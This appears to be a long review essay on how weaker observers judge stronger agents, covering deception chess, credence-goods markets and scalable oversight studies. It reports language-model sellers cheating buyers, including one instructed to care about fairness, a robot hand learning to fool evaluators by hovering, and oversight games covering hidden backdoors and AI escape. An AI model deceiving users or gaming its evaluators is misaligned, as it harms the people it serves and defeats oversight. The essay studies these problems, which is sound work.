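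In the second game, Conor was honest, and Blake and Henri were the liars. Max misunderstood chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one the advisers meant. On the 22nd move, Blake suggested capturing a rook with a knight. Conor insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was running short and Max captured at once. The opponent then took Max's queen and soon gave checkmate.

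Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying. He had thought Blake was the only liar, but when he heard there were two, he named Henri as the other with 90 per cent confidence. It isn't clear how sure he was about Blake before he lost his queen. If he already distrusted Blake by then, the game shows that a correct view of an adviser's aims may not be enough when there is no time to use it.

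So the winner was wrong about the advisers and the loser was right. This can happen because an observer who can tell good advice from bad can benefit from it without knowing what the adviser wants. The result of a game is therefore poor evidence of whether the player could identify the advisers' goals.

Two games can't establish much more than that. The second had a wider capability gap and ended in a loss, but it also had a different opponent, different liars and a player who struggled with the notation, so even the effect of the gap is uncertain. If players could pick the honest adviser half the time, when guessing would be right a third of the time, it would take about 50 games to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Each of these games took four people more than two hours, and Zane managed to organise only two.

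The liars were also amateurs who sometimes misjudged the position and rescued Alex by accident. A much stronger liar wouldn't have done that, and would have known which mistakes Alex was unlikely to notice.

### Moves that a weaker partner can follow up

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studused a strong player that knows a weak partner's likely mistakes and has a reason to allow for them. Chess players often copy an engine's move and then don't know how to continue. The researchers wanted engines whose plans a weaker player could take over at any moment.

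They set up two chess tasks in which two teams compete, each pairing a strong engine with a weak one. In the tag-team task, a coin toss before every move decides which partner plays it, and the partners cannot consult each other. In the other task, "hand and brain", the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chooses a move for a piece of that type.

The weak partner was Maia imitating a player rated 1100. The usual strong partner was a version of Leela rated about 3050. The researchers built three rivals to it:

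- Tree searches ahead using only Maia's own ideas about which moves are likely and which positions are good.
- Expector uses a model of Maia to work out which choice gives the best chance of winning on average. In the tag-team task, it considers how the next two coin tosses might fall.
- Attuned is Leela with extra training on 10,000 games in which it shared the moves with Maia.

The table shows each engine's share of the points against a team led by Leela, counting a draw as half a point. The last column shows how the tag-team versions did against Leela in ordinary chess without partners.

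| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55% | 12.5% |
| Maia itself | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three engines were much weaker than Leela when playing alone, but did better than Leela when paired with a weak partner. Their weakness does not explain this advantage, because Maia, which is also weaker than Leela, did very badly in the strong partner's role.

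Hamade and colleagues call a move interpretable if and only if a weaker agent can find an effective way to follow it up. Researchers can measure this by counting games won, without asking anyone for an explanation. Hamade and colleagues suggest this is useful in chess, where some good moves may have no short explanation. But a player can follow up a move well without understanding it. Maia, for example, does not infer what its partner was planning.

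Each strong engine could also win by luring its weak opponent into mistakes, so the points do not only measure how easily its weak partner could continue a plan. To separate the two effects, the researchers made one version of Expector that only set traps, which scored 62.5 per cent, and another that only helped its partner, which scored 57 per cent. Attuned showed no immediate helping effect. In hand and brain, Tree scored highest even though its choices made its partner's moves slightly worse on average.

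An engine that can predict a weak player's mistakes can therefore use that knowledge to help or harm the player, and the two uses affect the player's moves differently. In the tag-team games with Expector, its weak partner lost an average of 3.4 percentage points of winning chances per move, while the identical weak player on the other team lost 4.2. Someone who didn't know which player Expector was helping could take this difference as a clue. But the researchers needed Leela to measure these losses, and a player rated 1100 could not have done so unaided.

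How much an engine helps also depends on which partner it was built for. When the researchers paired the tag-team engines built for the 1100-rated partner with a partner rated 1900, Tree's score fell to 41.5 per cent and Expector's to 53 per cent. Engines built for the stronger partner did better with the weaker one, scoring between 51 and 55 per cent. The researchers suggest that engines built for a weak partner take more risks to set traps, which fail when better players avoid them.

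Expector also had a median score of 53.3 per cent when partnered with imitations of 23 individual people. It scored only 44 per cent with a weakened version of Stockfish, which was about as strong as the original partner but made different kinds of mistakes. No people took part in any of these games, so the results do not show whether a real player rated 1100 would find the engines' plans easier to continue.

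## Markets in which buyers cannot judge the expert's work

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one needed. If a car runs again after an expensive repair, the owner cannot tell whether a cheaper one would have worked as well. Similarly, a patient who recovers after an operation still doesn't know whether it was necessary. Shoppers, by contrast, can inspect clothes before buying them and can judge a wine by drinking it.

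A buyer who can't judge the work might still be able to judge the seller's motives. Economists have worked out how buyers can use prices and legal duties to infer whether a seller will cheat, and have tested the theory with real money.

### Three kinds of fraud

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways to cheat the buyer of a credence good. A mechanic can overtreat by replacing the engine of a car that needs only oil, undertreat by adding oil to a car that needs a new engine, or overcharge by adding oil and billing for a new engine.

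When a mechanic cheats, the car's owner can detect only undertreatment, because the car still doesn't run. After overtreatment or overcharging, the car runs and the owner leaves as satisfied as after an honest repair.

The problem seems to be common. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also cite a Department of Transportation survey, which estimated that more than half of car repairs are unnecessary. Neither figure proves dishonesty, because doctors' families may differ from other patients in health or attitude to surgery, and a mechanic who replaces a sound part may have misdiagnosed the fault. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model excludes such mistakes by assuming that sellers always diagnose correctly.

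### Reading motives from a price list

This example of the model uses numbers from later experiments. A working car is worth 10 to its owner. A minor repair costs the mechanic 2 and fixes only a minor fault, while a major repair costs 6 and fixes either kind. The two faults are equally likely. If the owner does not visit the mechanic, the owner and the mechanic each get 1.6. We assume for now that the owner can see which repair the mechanic does, so the mechanic cannot overcharge, and that the mechanic cares only about money.

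The mark-up is the price of a repair minus its cost to the mechanic. Suppose the mechanic charges 6 for a minor repair that costs 2, and 8 for a major repair that costs 6. The mark-ups are 4 and 2, so the minor repair is more profitable whatever is wrong with the car. The owner can therefore predict a minor repair before the mechanic inspects the car. A minor repair will work half the time, so the owner's average gain is 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, and a sensible owner won't hire the mechanic.

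The table shows this price list and three others. Each of those three is the most profitable of its kind that would still attract a sensible owner.

| Prices (minor, major) | Mark-ups | What the mechanic does | Owner's average gain | Mechanic's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 8 | 4, 2 | Always the minor repair | −1 | 1.6, since owners stay away |
| 3, 6 | 1, 0 | Always the minor repair | 2 | 1 |
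| 3, 8 | 1, 2 | Always the major repair | 2 | 2 |
| 6, 10 | 4, 4 | The repair the car needs | 2 | 4 |

The mechanic earns the most from the last price list. Its equal mark-ups remove the financial motive to recommend the wrong repair, and owners who understand this will pay more. A greedy mechanic who expects owners to work this out will therefore set equal mark-ups and recommend repairs honestly. Competition between mechanics lowers the prices, in this example usually to 3 and 7, but keeps the mark-ups equal.

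This inference is attractive for a weaker observer because the owner needs no knowledge of engines. But the owner must know the mechanic's costs, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this "obviously a very strong assumption". The owner must also assume that the mechanic's final goal is money. The price list then helps the owner predict the subgoal, which is the repair the mechanic will try to sell.

Costs can be hard to estimate even for someone who knows the price of every part. Many garages charge the same hourly rate for every job, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest this may be an example of equal mark-ups. In a busy garage it probably is, because an hour spent on one car is an hour taken from another. But in an empty garage the mechanic's time has no other use, so the longer job is more profitable. A car owner would have to know how busy the garage is to interpret the hourly rate.

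The argument is also weak because equal mark-ups leave the seller's behavior to depend on other motives. A mechanic who earns 4 either way has no financial reason to cheat or to be honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that sellers in this position do the right thing, and point out that a slight feeling of guilt would be enough. By the same reasoning, a mechanic with a slight grudge against the customer would cheat.

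The result also depends on customers being alike. If some are more likely than others to have a major fault, a monopolist does best by offering two price lists. Customers who probably have a minor fault choose the list with equal mark-ups and get an honest diagnosis. The rest find that list too expensive and knowingly choose a cheaper one under which they get the major repair whether or not they need it.

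### Verifiability and liability

Verifiability means the buyer can see and prove which treatment the seller provided. A garage that hands over the broken part offers something like this. Verifiability prevents overcharging, but the seller can still provide the wrong treatment. Liability means the seller has to solve the problem, which prevents undertreatment.

If neither rule applies, a selfish mechanic always does the minor repair and charges for the major one. Owners who foresee this will pay at most 3, which leaves the mechanic a profit of 1. The mechanic would get 1.6 by not trading, so in theory the market collapses.

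With liability alone, the mechanic does the repair the car needs. The mechanic can charge the major price for either repair, so an unnecessary major repair would cost the mechanic 4 more without increasing the bill. The owner expects to pay the major price every time and accepts it if it is 8 or less. Owners with minor faults pay for work the mechanic did not do, but they knew in advance what they would pay and that the car would run.

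With both rules, only overtreatment is left. The owner then just has to check that the major repair doesn't have the higher mark-up.

In theory, either liability or verifiability is enough to make the market fully efficient. But verifiability works only if buyers compare mark-ups and draw the right conclusion, while liability protects even buyers who know nothing about the seller's costs or motives.

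### The laboratory test

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested these predictions on 936 students. Groups of four buyers and four sellers traded for 16 rounds with the costs and values given above. Sellers posted two prices, buyers decided whether to trade, and sellers then learned what each buyer needed.

The table shows the results when the computer paired buyers and sellers at random. Undertreatment is the share of buyers with a major problem who got the minor treatment. Overtreatment is the share of buyers with a minor problem who got the major treatment. The last column shows how much of the possible gain from trade the players achieved.

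| Rule | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging | Gain achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 6% | 88% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 5% | Not possible | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Not possible | 2% | 75% | 84% |
| Both | 82% | Not possible | 3% | Not possible | 81% |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts, but verifiability hardly worked. Two of the researchers had opened a 2006 article with the advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. The 2011 article notes the irony and concludes that such advice cannot be an effective remedy.

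Verifiability failed partly because sellers posted equal mark-ups only about 4 per cent of the time. About 95 per cent of their price lists made the minor treatment more profitable. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which would split the gains equally between buyer and seller if the seller were honest. Buyers accepted half of these offers, but would have refused most of them if they had understood mark-ups. They earned an average of 1.06 per round, when they would have earned 1.6 by staying out.

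Buyers seem to have learned more from being cheated than from prices. When liability did not apply, they traded 57 per cent of the time after a successful treatment and 32 per cent after an undertreatment.

Buyers did somewhat better when they could choose among four competing sellers. Without either rule, only the major price should matter, because a selfish seller will always charge it. In that condition, 68 per cent of buyers who traded chose a seller with the lowest major price, and 13 per cent chose one who was cheapest only for the minor treatment. With verifiability, where both prices should matter, these shares were 52 and 23 per cent. Dulleck and colleagues consider this largely consistent with the theory. But buyers would also pay more attention to the minor price if they realised they might now be charged it, even without comparing mark-ups. Sellers still undertreated 53 per cent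 of buyers with a major problem.

The sellers responded to mark-ups more clearly. With verifiability, they never overtreated at prices of 7 and 8, but did so 38 per cent of the time at prices of 4 and 8, where the mark-ups are equal and the theory predicts honesty. Some sellers probably disliked earning less than the buyer. At 4 and 8 the seller gains 2 either way, while a buyer with a minor problem gains 6 from the minor treatment and 2 from the major one. An envious seller can therefore reduce the buyer's gain to 2 without earning less. A buyer who inferred this seller's motives from the prices, as the theory recommends, would have been wrong.

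Sellers' motives also varied. When neither rule applied, more than a quarter always gave the minor treatment and charged for the major one, but 27 per cent gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. In a follow-up study, the same researchers found that only a minority of sellers behaved as if they cared only about their own earnings.

Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds did not solve the problem. In markets without competition or either rule, it raised trade from 45 to 63 per cent and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent. But undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56 per cent, and buyers earned an average of 0.75 per round, compared with 1.00 when sellers were anonymous. A seller who always gives the minor treatment satisfies every buyer with a minor problem, so a dishonest seller can have a good record with half of the buyers.

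### Taxis, computers and dentists

In laboratory experiments, buyers know they are playing a game in which sellers can cheat. In field experiments, researchers send trained customers to real sellers who don't know they are being watched.

In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) sent passengers on taxi rides in Athens posing as locals, as Greeks from elsewhere or as foreigners. Drivers took significantly longer detours, a form of overtreatment, with passengers who seemed not to know the best route. Passengers who seemed not to know the local tariffs were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. How rich the passengers seemed made no apparent difference.

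The drivers evidently estimated what each passenger could check, and cheated where the passenger could not. Balafoutas (2013) concludes that information is key to preventing this. That is reasonable for taxis, since a visitor can look up the route and the tariff in a few minutes, but it is less helpful for a patient who would need years of training to check a diagnosis.

Experts also tend to charge more when someone else is paying. In another taxi experiment, drivers were about 13 per cent more likely to overcharge passengers who mentioned that their employer would reimburse the fare. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found a larger effect in 2016, when they took computers to repair shops. The average bill was about €70, and more than 80 per cent higher when the customer said that an insurance company would pay. The insured customers knew no less about computers than the others, but the shops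 presumably expected them to care less about the bill.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports that in a later field experiment by the same three researchers, online ratings improved outcomes, but letting customers diagnose the problem themselves did not. Unlike the private memories of the students in the laboratory, a bad rating from one customer can drive many others away from the seller.

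In a field experiment published in 2020, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28 per cent recommended treatment. Dentists with spare capacity, who had more reason to seek extra work, did so more often. Some of the 28 per cent may have sincerely disagreed about what the patient needed, but it is hard to see why honest disagreement would depend on how busy they were.

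These studies found a lot of overtreatment, which was rare in the laboratory. Dulleck and colleagues suggest several reasons why it is more common in medicine. Doctors often cannot set their own prices, so the more expensive treatment may be more profitable. Insurers pay most of the bills. A doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis and could be sued for undertreating also has a reason to overtreat.

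### Language models as sellers

Erlei's 2025 study repeated the laboratory market but replaced some or all of the human sellers with copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Each buyer could choose among four sellers and traded at most once under each rule. People had to answer questions about the rules correctly to take part, and about 60 per cent did not qualify, so those who remained understood the game unusually well.

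When the sellers were people, about two-thirds of buyers traded if there was no liability, and nearly four-fifths traded if there was. These sellers were fairly honest, even though they would never meet the buyer again. Only 15 to 20 per cent of them overcharged, and about 30 per cent planned to cheat at least one buyer.

The models that faced human buyers had instructions to maximise only the seller's earnings, and they cheated whenever the rules allowed it. Without either rule, between 44 and 50 per cent of buyers chose to trade with the models, compared with 66 per cent when the sellers were people. With liability, buyers were as willing to trade with the models as with people.

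One version of the model also had records of 300 human buyers' choices in its instructions. Under verifiability it charged 4 and 8, which are equal mark-ups, while the version without the records charged 4 and 7. The extra unit on the major price seems to have reassured buyers. About two-thirds of them traded with the model, as many as traded with people. The model then gave every buyer the minor treatment. It gained nothing by this, since it earned 2 from either treatment, but buyers earned an average of 1, less than the 1.6 they would have had by staying out.

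These buyers apparently read the prices correctly but still misjudged the seller. Knowing that a seller gains nothing by cheating is reassuring only if the seller is honest when honesty and cheating are equally profitable. This model was not honest in that situation, though most people probably would be.

### Disclosing the objective

Erlei also let human sellers hand over their decisions to the model, and a large majority did. Some had to use a model that maximised the seller's earnings. Others could choose its objective, and the two most popular choices were maximising the seller's earnings and maximising the total earnings of buyer and seller. About a fifth chose a model whose only objective was fairness between the two. Only some buyers could see the model's objective.

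Disclosing the model's objective increased trade only when sellers could choose that objective. In that case, without verifiability or liability, disclosure raised the share of buyers who traded from 66 to 80 per cent. When every model was selfish, it lowered the share from 70 to 56 per cent, because buyers who knew the model's objective preferred to stay away or deal with a person. Buyers still earned more on average when they could see that the model was selfish.

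The table shows the results without either rule. Earnings are averages per person, and efficiency is the players' total income as a share of the most they could have earned.

| Objective | Buyers see it? | Efficiency | Buyer's earnings | Seller's earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by the seller | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the seller | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
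| Always selfish | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When sellers could choose the objective but buyers couldn't see it, 53 per cent of buyers went to a selfish model, probably because it had the lowest prices. That share fell to 11 per cent when buyers could see the objective, while the share who went to a model that maximised total earnings rose from 20 to 58 per cent. Buyers made good use of a truthful statement of what the seller wanted. But sellers as a group earned most from selfish models whose objective was hidden, so they would have little reason to disclose it.

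The buyers could trust the disclosed objective because the experimenter had put it into the model's instructions. In an ordinary market, a selfish seller could claim to have chosen a generous model. Erlei acknowledges that without regulation, buyers would probably dismiss such claims as empty.

Even a true statement of a seller's objective can mislead buyers. In simulations where both sellers and buyers were models, a seller instructed to maximise total earnings overcharged 92 per cent of the time under liability. This is consistent with its objective, since overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total, but a buyer might not expect it from a model described as caring about both sides. A seller instructed to care only about fairness still undertreated about half of the buyers with major problems under verifiability. This is much harder to reconcile with its instructions,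 so a buyer who knew them would have predicted wrongly.

### Markets made up of language models

When both sides of the market were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the buyers never traded without liability and always traded with it. They assumed that every seller was selfish. This protected them from selfish sellers but also made them refuse good offers from honest ones.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran similar simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They gave the sellers one of three objectives or none, and the buyers saw only prices. In single-round markets, the buyers showed little sign of comparing mark-ups. Under verifiability, selfish sellers charged an average of 5 for the minor treatment and 9 for the major one, which gave them the same mark-up on both, and no buyer traded with them. Sellers with no stated objective charged 4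 and 7, which made the minor treatment more profitable, and every buyer traded.

The buyers were right to avoid the selfish sellers, who planned to cheat despite the equal mark-ups. But the sellers with no stated objective also planned to cheat, and buyers who trusted them could expect to earn only 1 instead of 1.6. Both decisions are what we would expect if buyers looked only at how high the prices were.

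Erlei and Meub also simulated markets lasting 16 rounds and compared them with the human data from 2011. The table covers markets that had competition, anonymous sellers and neither rule. Sellers' earnings are not quite comparable, because sellers without customers received 1.6 if they were human and nothing if they were models.

| Sellers | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Buyer's earnings per round | Seller's earnings per round |
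| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 73% | 79% | 1.21 | 2.36 |
| Model with no stated objective | Almost 100% | 62% | 1.61 | 2.04 |
| Model maximising its own earnings | 100% | 99% | 2.50 | 1.31 |
| Model caring only about fairness | 2% | 4% | 5.55 | −0.01 |
| Model maximising total earnings | 6% | 7% | 6.23 | −0.82 |

The instructions given to the sellers mattered far more than anything the buyers did. One sentence in a prompt cut undertreatment from 100 to 2 per cent. The buyers did not make the sellers honest, but they did force prices down, which is why they earned more from selfish models than people had earned from other people.

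Experience didn't reliably help the buyers either. When the sellers were selfish and neither rule applied, letting buyers recognise individual sellers reduced the four buyers' total earnings over 16 rounds from 160 to 55, less than the 102 they would have earned by never trading. When the sellers had no stated objective, the same change raised the buyers' earnings from 103 to 184. Erlei and Meub find no consistent benefit from reputation, and none from verifiability unless the sellers care about the buyers.

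Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may well be better at comparing mark-ups. The more lasting problem is that a buyer that sees only prices cannot see the instructions that determine whether it will be cheated.

### When money is not the motive

The buyers in all these markets had a large advantage over most observers of stronger agents, because they could list the seller's likely motives. Sellers wanted money, or sometimes fairness or a good result for everyone. A buyer who knows the motive and the costs can calculate what the seller gains from each treatment. This calculation is impossible if the final goal is unknown. In the Deception Chess games, for example, two of the advisers wanted the player to lose. Paying them the same amount for every suggestion would have equalized their mark-ups, but they would still have recommended bad moves.

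Liability doesn't require the buyer to understand the seller, so it may be more useful when the capability gap is large. But it works only if someone can recognise and prove failure, and if the seller cares about the penalty. Dulleck and colleagues note that patients may be unable to prove in court that they are still in pain, and that a treatment may fail because of something the patient did. Liability also doesn't protect against an agent whose harmful work looks like success, such as a surgeon who performs an unnecessary operation on a patient who then recovers.

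The capability gap in the experiments was also unusual, because the student sellers were no more skilled than the student buyers and differed from them only in knowing which treatment each buyer needed. Every diagnosis was correct, so sellers who provided the wrong treatment always did so by choice. Real experts also make mistakes. Xue and colleagues found in 2019 that a lack of diagnostic knowledge was an important cause of inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions in rural China. Paying those doctors the same for every treatment would not improve their diagnoses.

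## Weaker judges and auditors of language models

Someone using a language model that knows more than they do may want to know whether its answers are right and what goal it is pursuing. These questions need different evidence, because a model with a hidden goal can give correct answers for as long as they serve that goal, and a model whose only goal is to help can still be wrong. Most experiments have asked people or weaker models to judge answers, and far fewer have asked them to identify a goal.

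### Checking a model that is usually right

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well people can do this by researching questions online. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw the answer and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4 and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and revised their estimate again. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. It answered 36 of the 48 questions (75 per cent) correctly.

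GPT-4 also gave half of the participants six suggestions for what to look up to check its answer. Their final answers were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accepting every answer without checking would have scored 75 per cent, so about 16 hours of research per person did not improve accuracy.

Participants became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. When they found no contradiction, many participants took that as support. One who had settled on a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

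This reasoning is partly right. Failing to find an error is evidence that there is none, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find an error if there was one. Suppose an observer thinks the model's answer is 75 per cent likely to be right, and that the search never turns up an objection to a right answer. Finding nothing should raise the observer's confidence to 97 per cent if the search would expose a wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, but only to 79 per cent if it would expose one 20 per cent of the time.

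A weaker observer's searches are probably closer to the second kind. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to review GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly. The experts judged only 39 per cent of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer, and 55 per cent of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A participant could therefore work through most of the list, find that everything agreed with the model, and learn very little.

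The participants' research had some value, since they moved less toward the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. It also roughly doubled the odds they gave the correct answer. But anyone could get a similar gain by trusting the model more, because it was right three times out of four.

### Knowing the answer already

Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people working without it. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

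Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts of those conversations. On MMLU, a set of factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. People did best when they sent none. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

A person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, even if neither evaluates the other's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 per cent of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives them a score of 55 per cent. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time on every kind of question, and the person uses its answers instead of guessing, the team will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82 per cent. With a model that is right 98 per cent of the time, the team would score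 98.8 per cent. The person would then add less than one percentage point, and would be unable to notice the model's mistakes on the questions they couldn't answer.

We can't tell from the transcripts how much of the earlier success this explains, because people may have sent more messages when a question was harder, which would produce the same pattern. In Bowman and colleagues' second task, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. They could hardly have known the answers already, and the number of messages they sent had no clear relation to their accuracy. So the evaluators' own knowledge probably contributed to the success on factual questions, but it can't explain everything.

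A longer preprint of the study, *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), describes another experiment, in which 192 people could freely question the weaker GPT-3.5. Each person answered four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly. The researchers gave participants the interrogation tactics that had seemed to work in 2022. People were right 55 per cent of the time before the conversation and 71 per cent afterwards, still below the model's 75 per cent.

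Questioning the model did sometimes expose a mistake. In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. The model had changed its answer by itself in 20 of these, and in 40 others the participant had got it to contradict itself or had pieced together the right answer from its responses. Recchia and colleagues warn that such questioning would probably not work against a model that lies competently, or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other.

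### Debate before weaker judges

Another way to help a weaker judge is debate, in which two strong models argue for opposite answers. Each model has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't need to find them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

Debate has a clear advantage over a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues cite two studies with this setup, by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024, in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing the consultant. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. A persuasive adviser who is assigned a side at random is almost the worst adviser a novice could have, so these studies compared debate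 with a weak alternative.

In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. This is harder to beat, because a judge who always agrees will be right as often as the model is. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared it with debate, using weak language models as judges, and found that debate had no consistent advantage overall. Debate helped when the stronger model was wrong and hurt when it was right. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which human judges of a leading model did better with any other oversight method than with open consultancy.

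In their own experiment with GPT-3.5, half of the participants read a small debate, with one argument for each answer, before talking to the model. They scored 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, and the difference was not significant. But they were clearly more accurate on the questions that the model itself got wrong, which is encouraging because those are the cases where a judge is needed. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, though, and the participants who read the debate also gave less well calibrated probabilities overall.

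The last result arose because the people who saw no opposing arguments mostly deferred to the model with high confidence, and the model was usually right. An observer can therefore look well calibrated just by trusting a trustworthy agent. If a new model were right only half the time, or lied about one subject, the same habit would make the observer badly overconfident.

### When the evaluator is mistaken about what happened

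Judges' mistakes matter more when developers train a model on the judges' verdicts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early example in which researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched videos of the hand and approved when it seemed to have grasped the ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, so their approval taught the robot to hover there.

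Lang and Forré propose working out what the evaluator believed had happened and treating the verdict as a judgment of that. If the evaluator approved because they thought the hand was holding the ball, the developer should conclude that the evaluator values grasping and shouldn't credit the robot for hovering. Here the system being trained has to infer the goals of a person who misunderstands its behaviour.

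The proposal describes behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. Suppose R(ω) is how much the evaluator likes feature ω, and b(ω) is how strongly they believe it to be present in a video. Their rating is then

rating = sum over all features ω of b(ω) × R(ω)

The true value of the behaviour has the same form, with each feature's real strength in place of b(ω). If the developer knows the beliefs b, each rating gives one equation in the unknown values R.

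Suppose there are two features, grasping and hovering. The evaluator mistakes every video filmed from the front for a grasp and gives it 10 points. The developer learns that the evaluator values grasping at 10 but learns nothing about hovering, which could be worth 0, 10 or −50. More videos from the same angle won't help. If a video from the side shows the gap between the hand and the object, and the evaluator gives it 0 points, the developer learns that hovering is worth 0.

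Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the feature combinations the evaluator believes occur in the full set of videos can be scaled and added to produce every combination that can really occur. The evaluator doesn't have to judge each feature separately. If two features always occur together, for example, knowing what the pair is worth is enough.

Lang and Forré acknowledge that the theory unrealistically assumes the developer knows what the evaluator believed. They show that a less exact model of the evaluator's beliefs can be used instead if it can represent everything the true model could. They suggest building it from the internal features of a large language model, which are similar to the concept vectors that researchers extracted from AlphaZero. The proposal is so far only mathematical and has not been tested on people.

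Having the stronger system model the evaluator's mistakes has one advantage, since a strong system can simulate a weaker mind more easily than the reverse. But the evaluator then depends on the system's account of those mistakes. Someone would have to check that account, and a system with a hidden aim could benefit from making it inaccurate.

### Finding the hostile player

A judge can assess an answer without forming any view of the model's aims, but villagers in the party game Mafia have to infer which player secretly wants to eliminate them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game with five villagers and one Mafia player. Each night the Mafia player eliminated a villager, and each day the survivors discussed who the Mafia player might be and voted to eliminate somebody. The villagers won if they eliminated the Mafia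 player, and the Mafia player won once only one villager was left.

Mafia was one of four games in which a weaker observer tried to stop a stronger agent. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models based on which answers people prefer. They also gave each model separate ratings as observer and as agent in each game, then fitted lines to show how these ratings change with general ability. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed if the agent's Chatbot Arena rating were 400 points higher than the observer's.

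| Game | What the observer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Find the hostile player | Detection improves faster than deception | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | Judges improve but debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | Attackers improve faster than detectors | 10.0% |
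| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Observers improve but agents hardly do | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge would get 50 per cent by tossing a coin. At this gap, listening to the debate is estimated to add less than two percentage points to that.

The estimates assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues calculated this for up to 20 steps and kept the best result. Since a single step was among the options, an observer who faced the agent directly across the whole gap would do no better than the table suggests.

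Splitting the gap between observer and agent into steps helps only if the game favours the observer. Suppose a lead in general rating carries over fully to the game, and an observer and agent with equal ratings are evenly matched. An observer rated 400 points below the agent then succeeds 9 per cent of the time in a single step. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24 per cent of the time, but both succeed only 6 per cent of the time. If the rules instead gave the observer an advantage worth 400 points, a single step would succeed half the time and both of the smaller steps would succeed 58 per cent of the time.

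In Mafia, the estimated success rate falls as the gap widens, although the best number of steps increases. Detection improves faster than deception, which helps the villagers, but not enough to make up for a large gap.

There is some reason to doubt the exact figure. If the villagers eliminated someone at random each day, without discussion, they would win 38 per cent of games that begin by day and 47 per cent of those that begin at night. The figure implies that they would do worse than this in a direct game across a 400-point gap. That could happen if a clever Mafia player persuades the others to eliminate innocent players. But the fitted lines could also be wrong at such a large gap, since the 14 models in the study differed by at most 274 points.

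Mafia also simplifies goal inference. The villagers know that exactly one player is hostile and what that player wants, so they only have to work out which of the six players it is. The hostile player has been instructed to be hostile, and an instructed aim may not resemble one that a model picked up in training. The villagers could also eliminate the right player by luck, so a win doesn't prove that they identified the player's aim.

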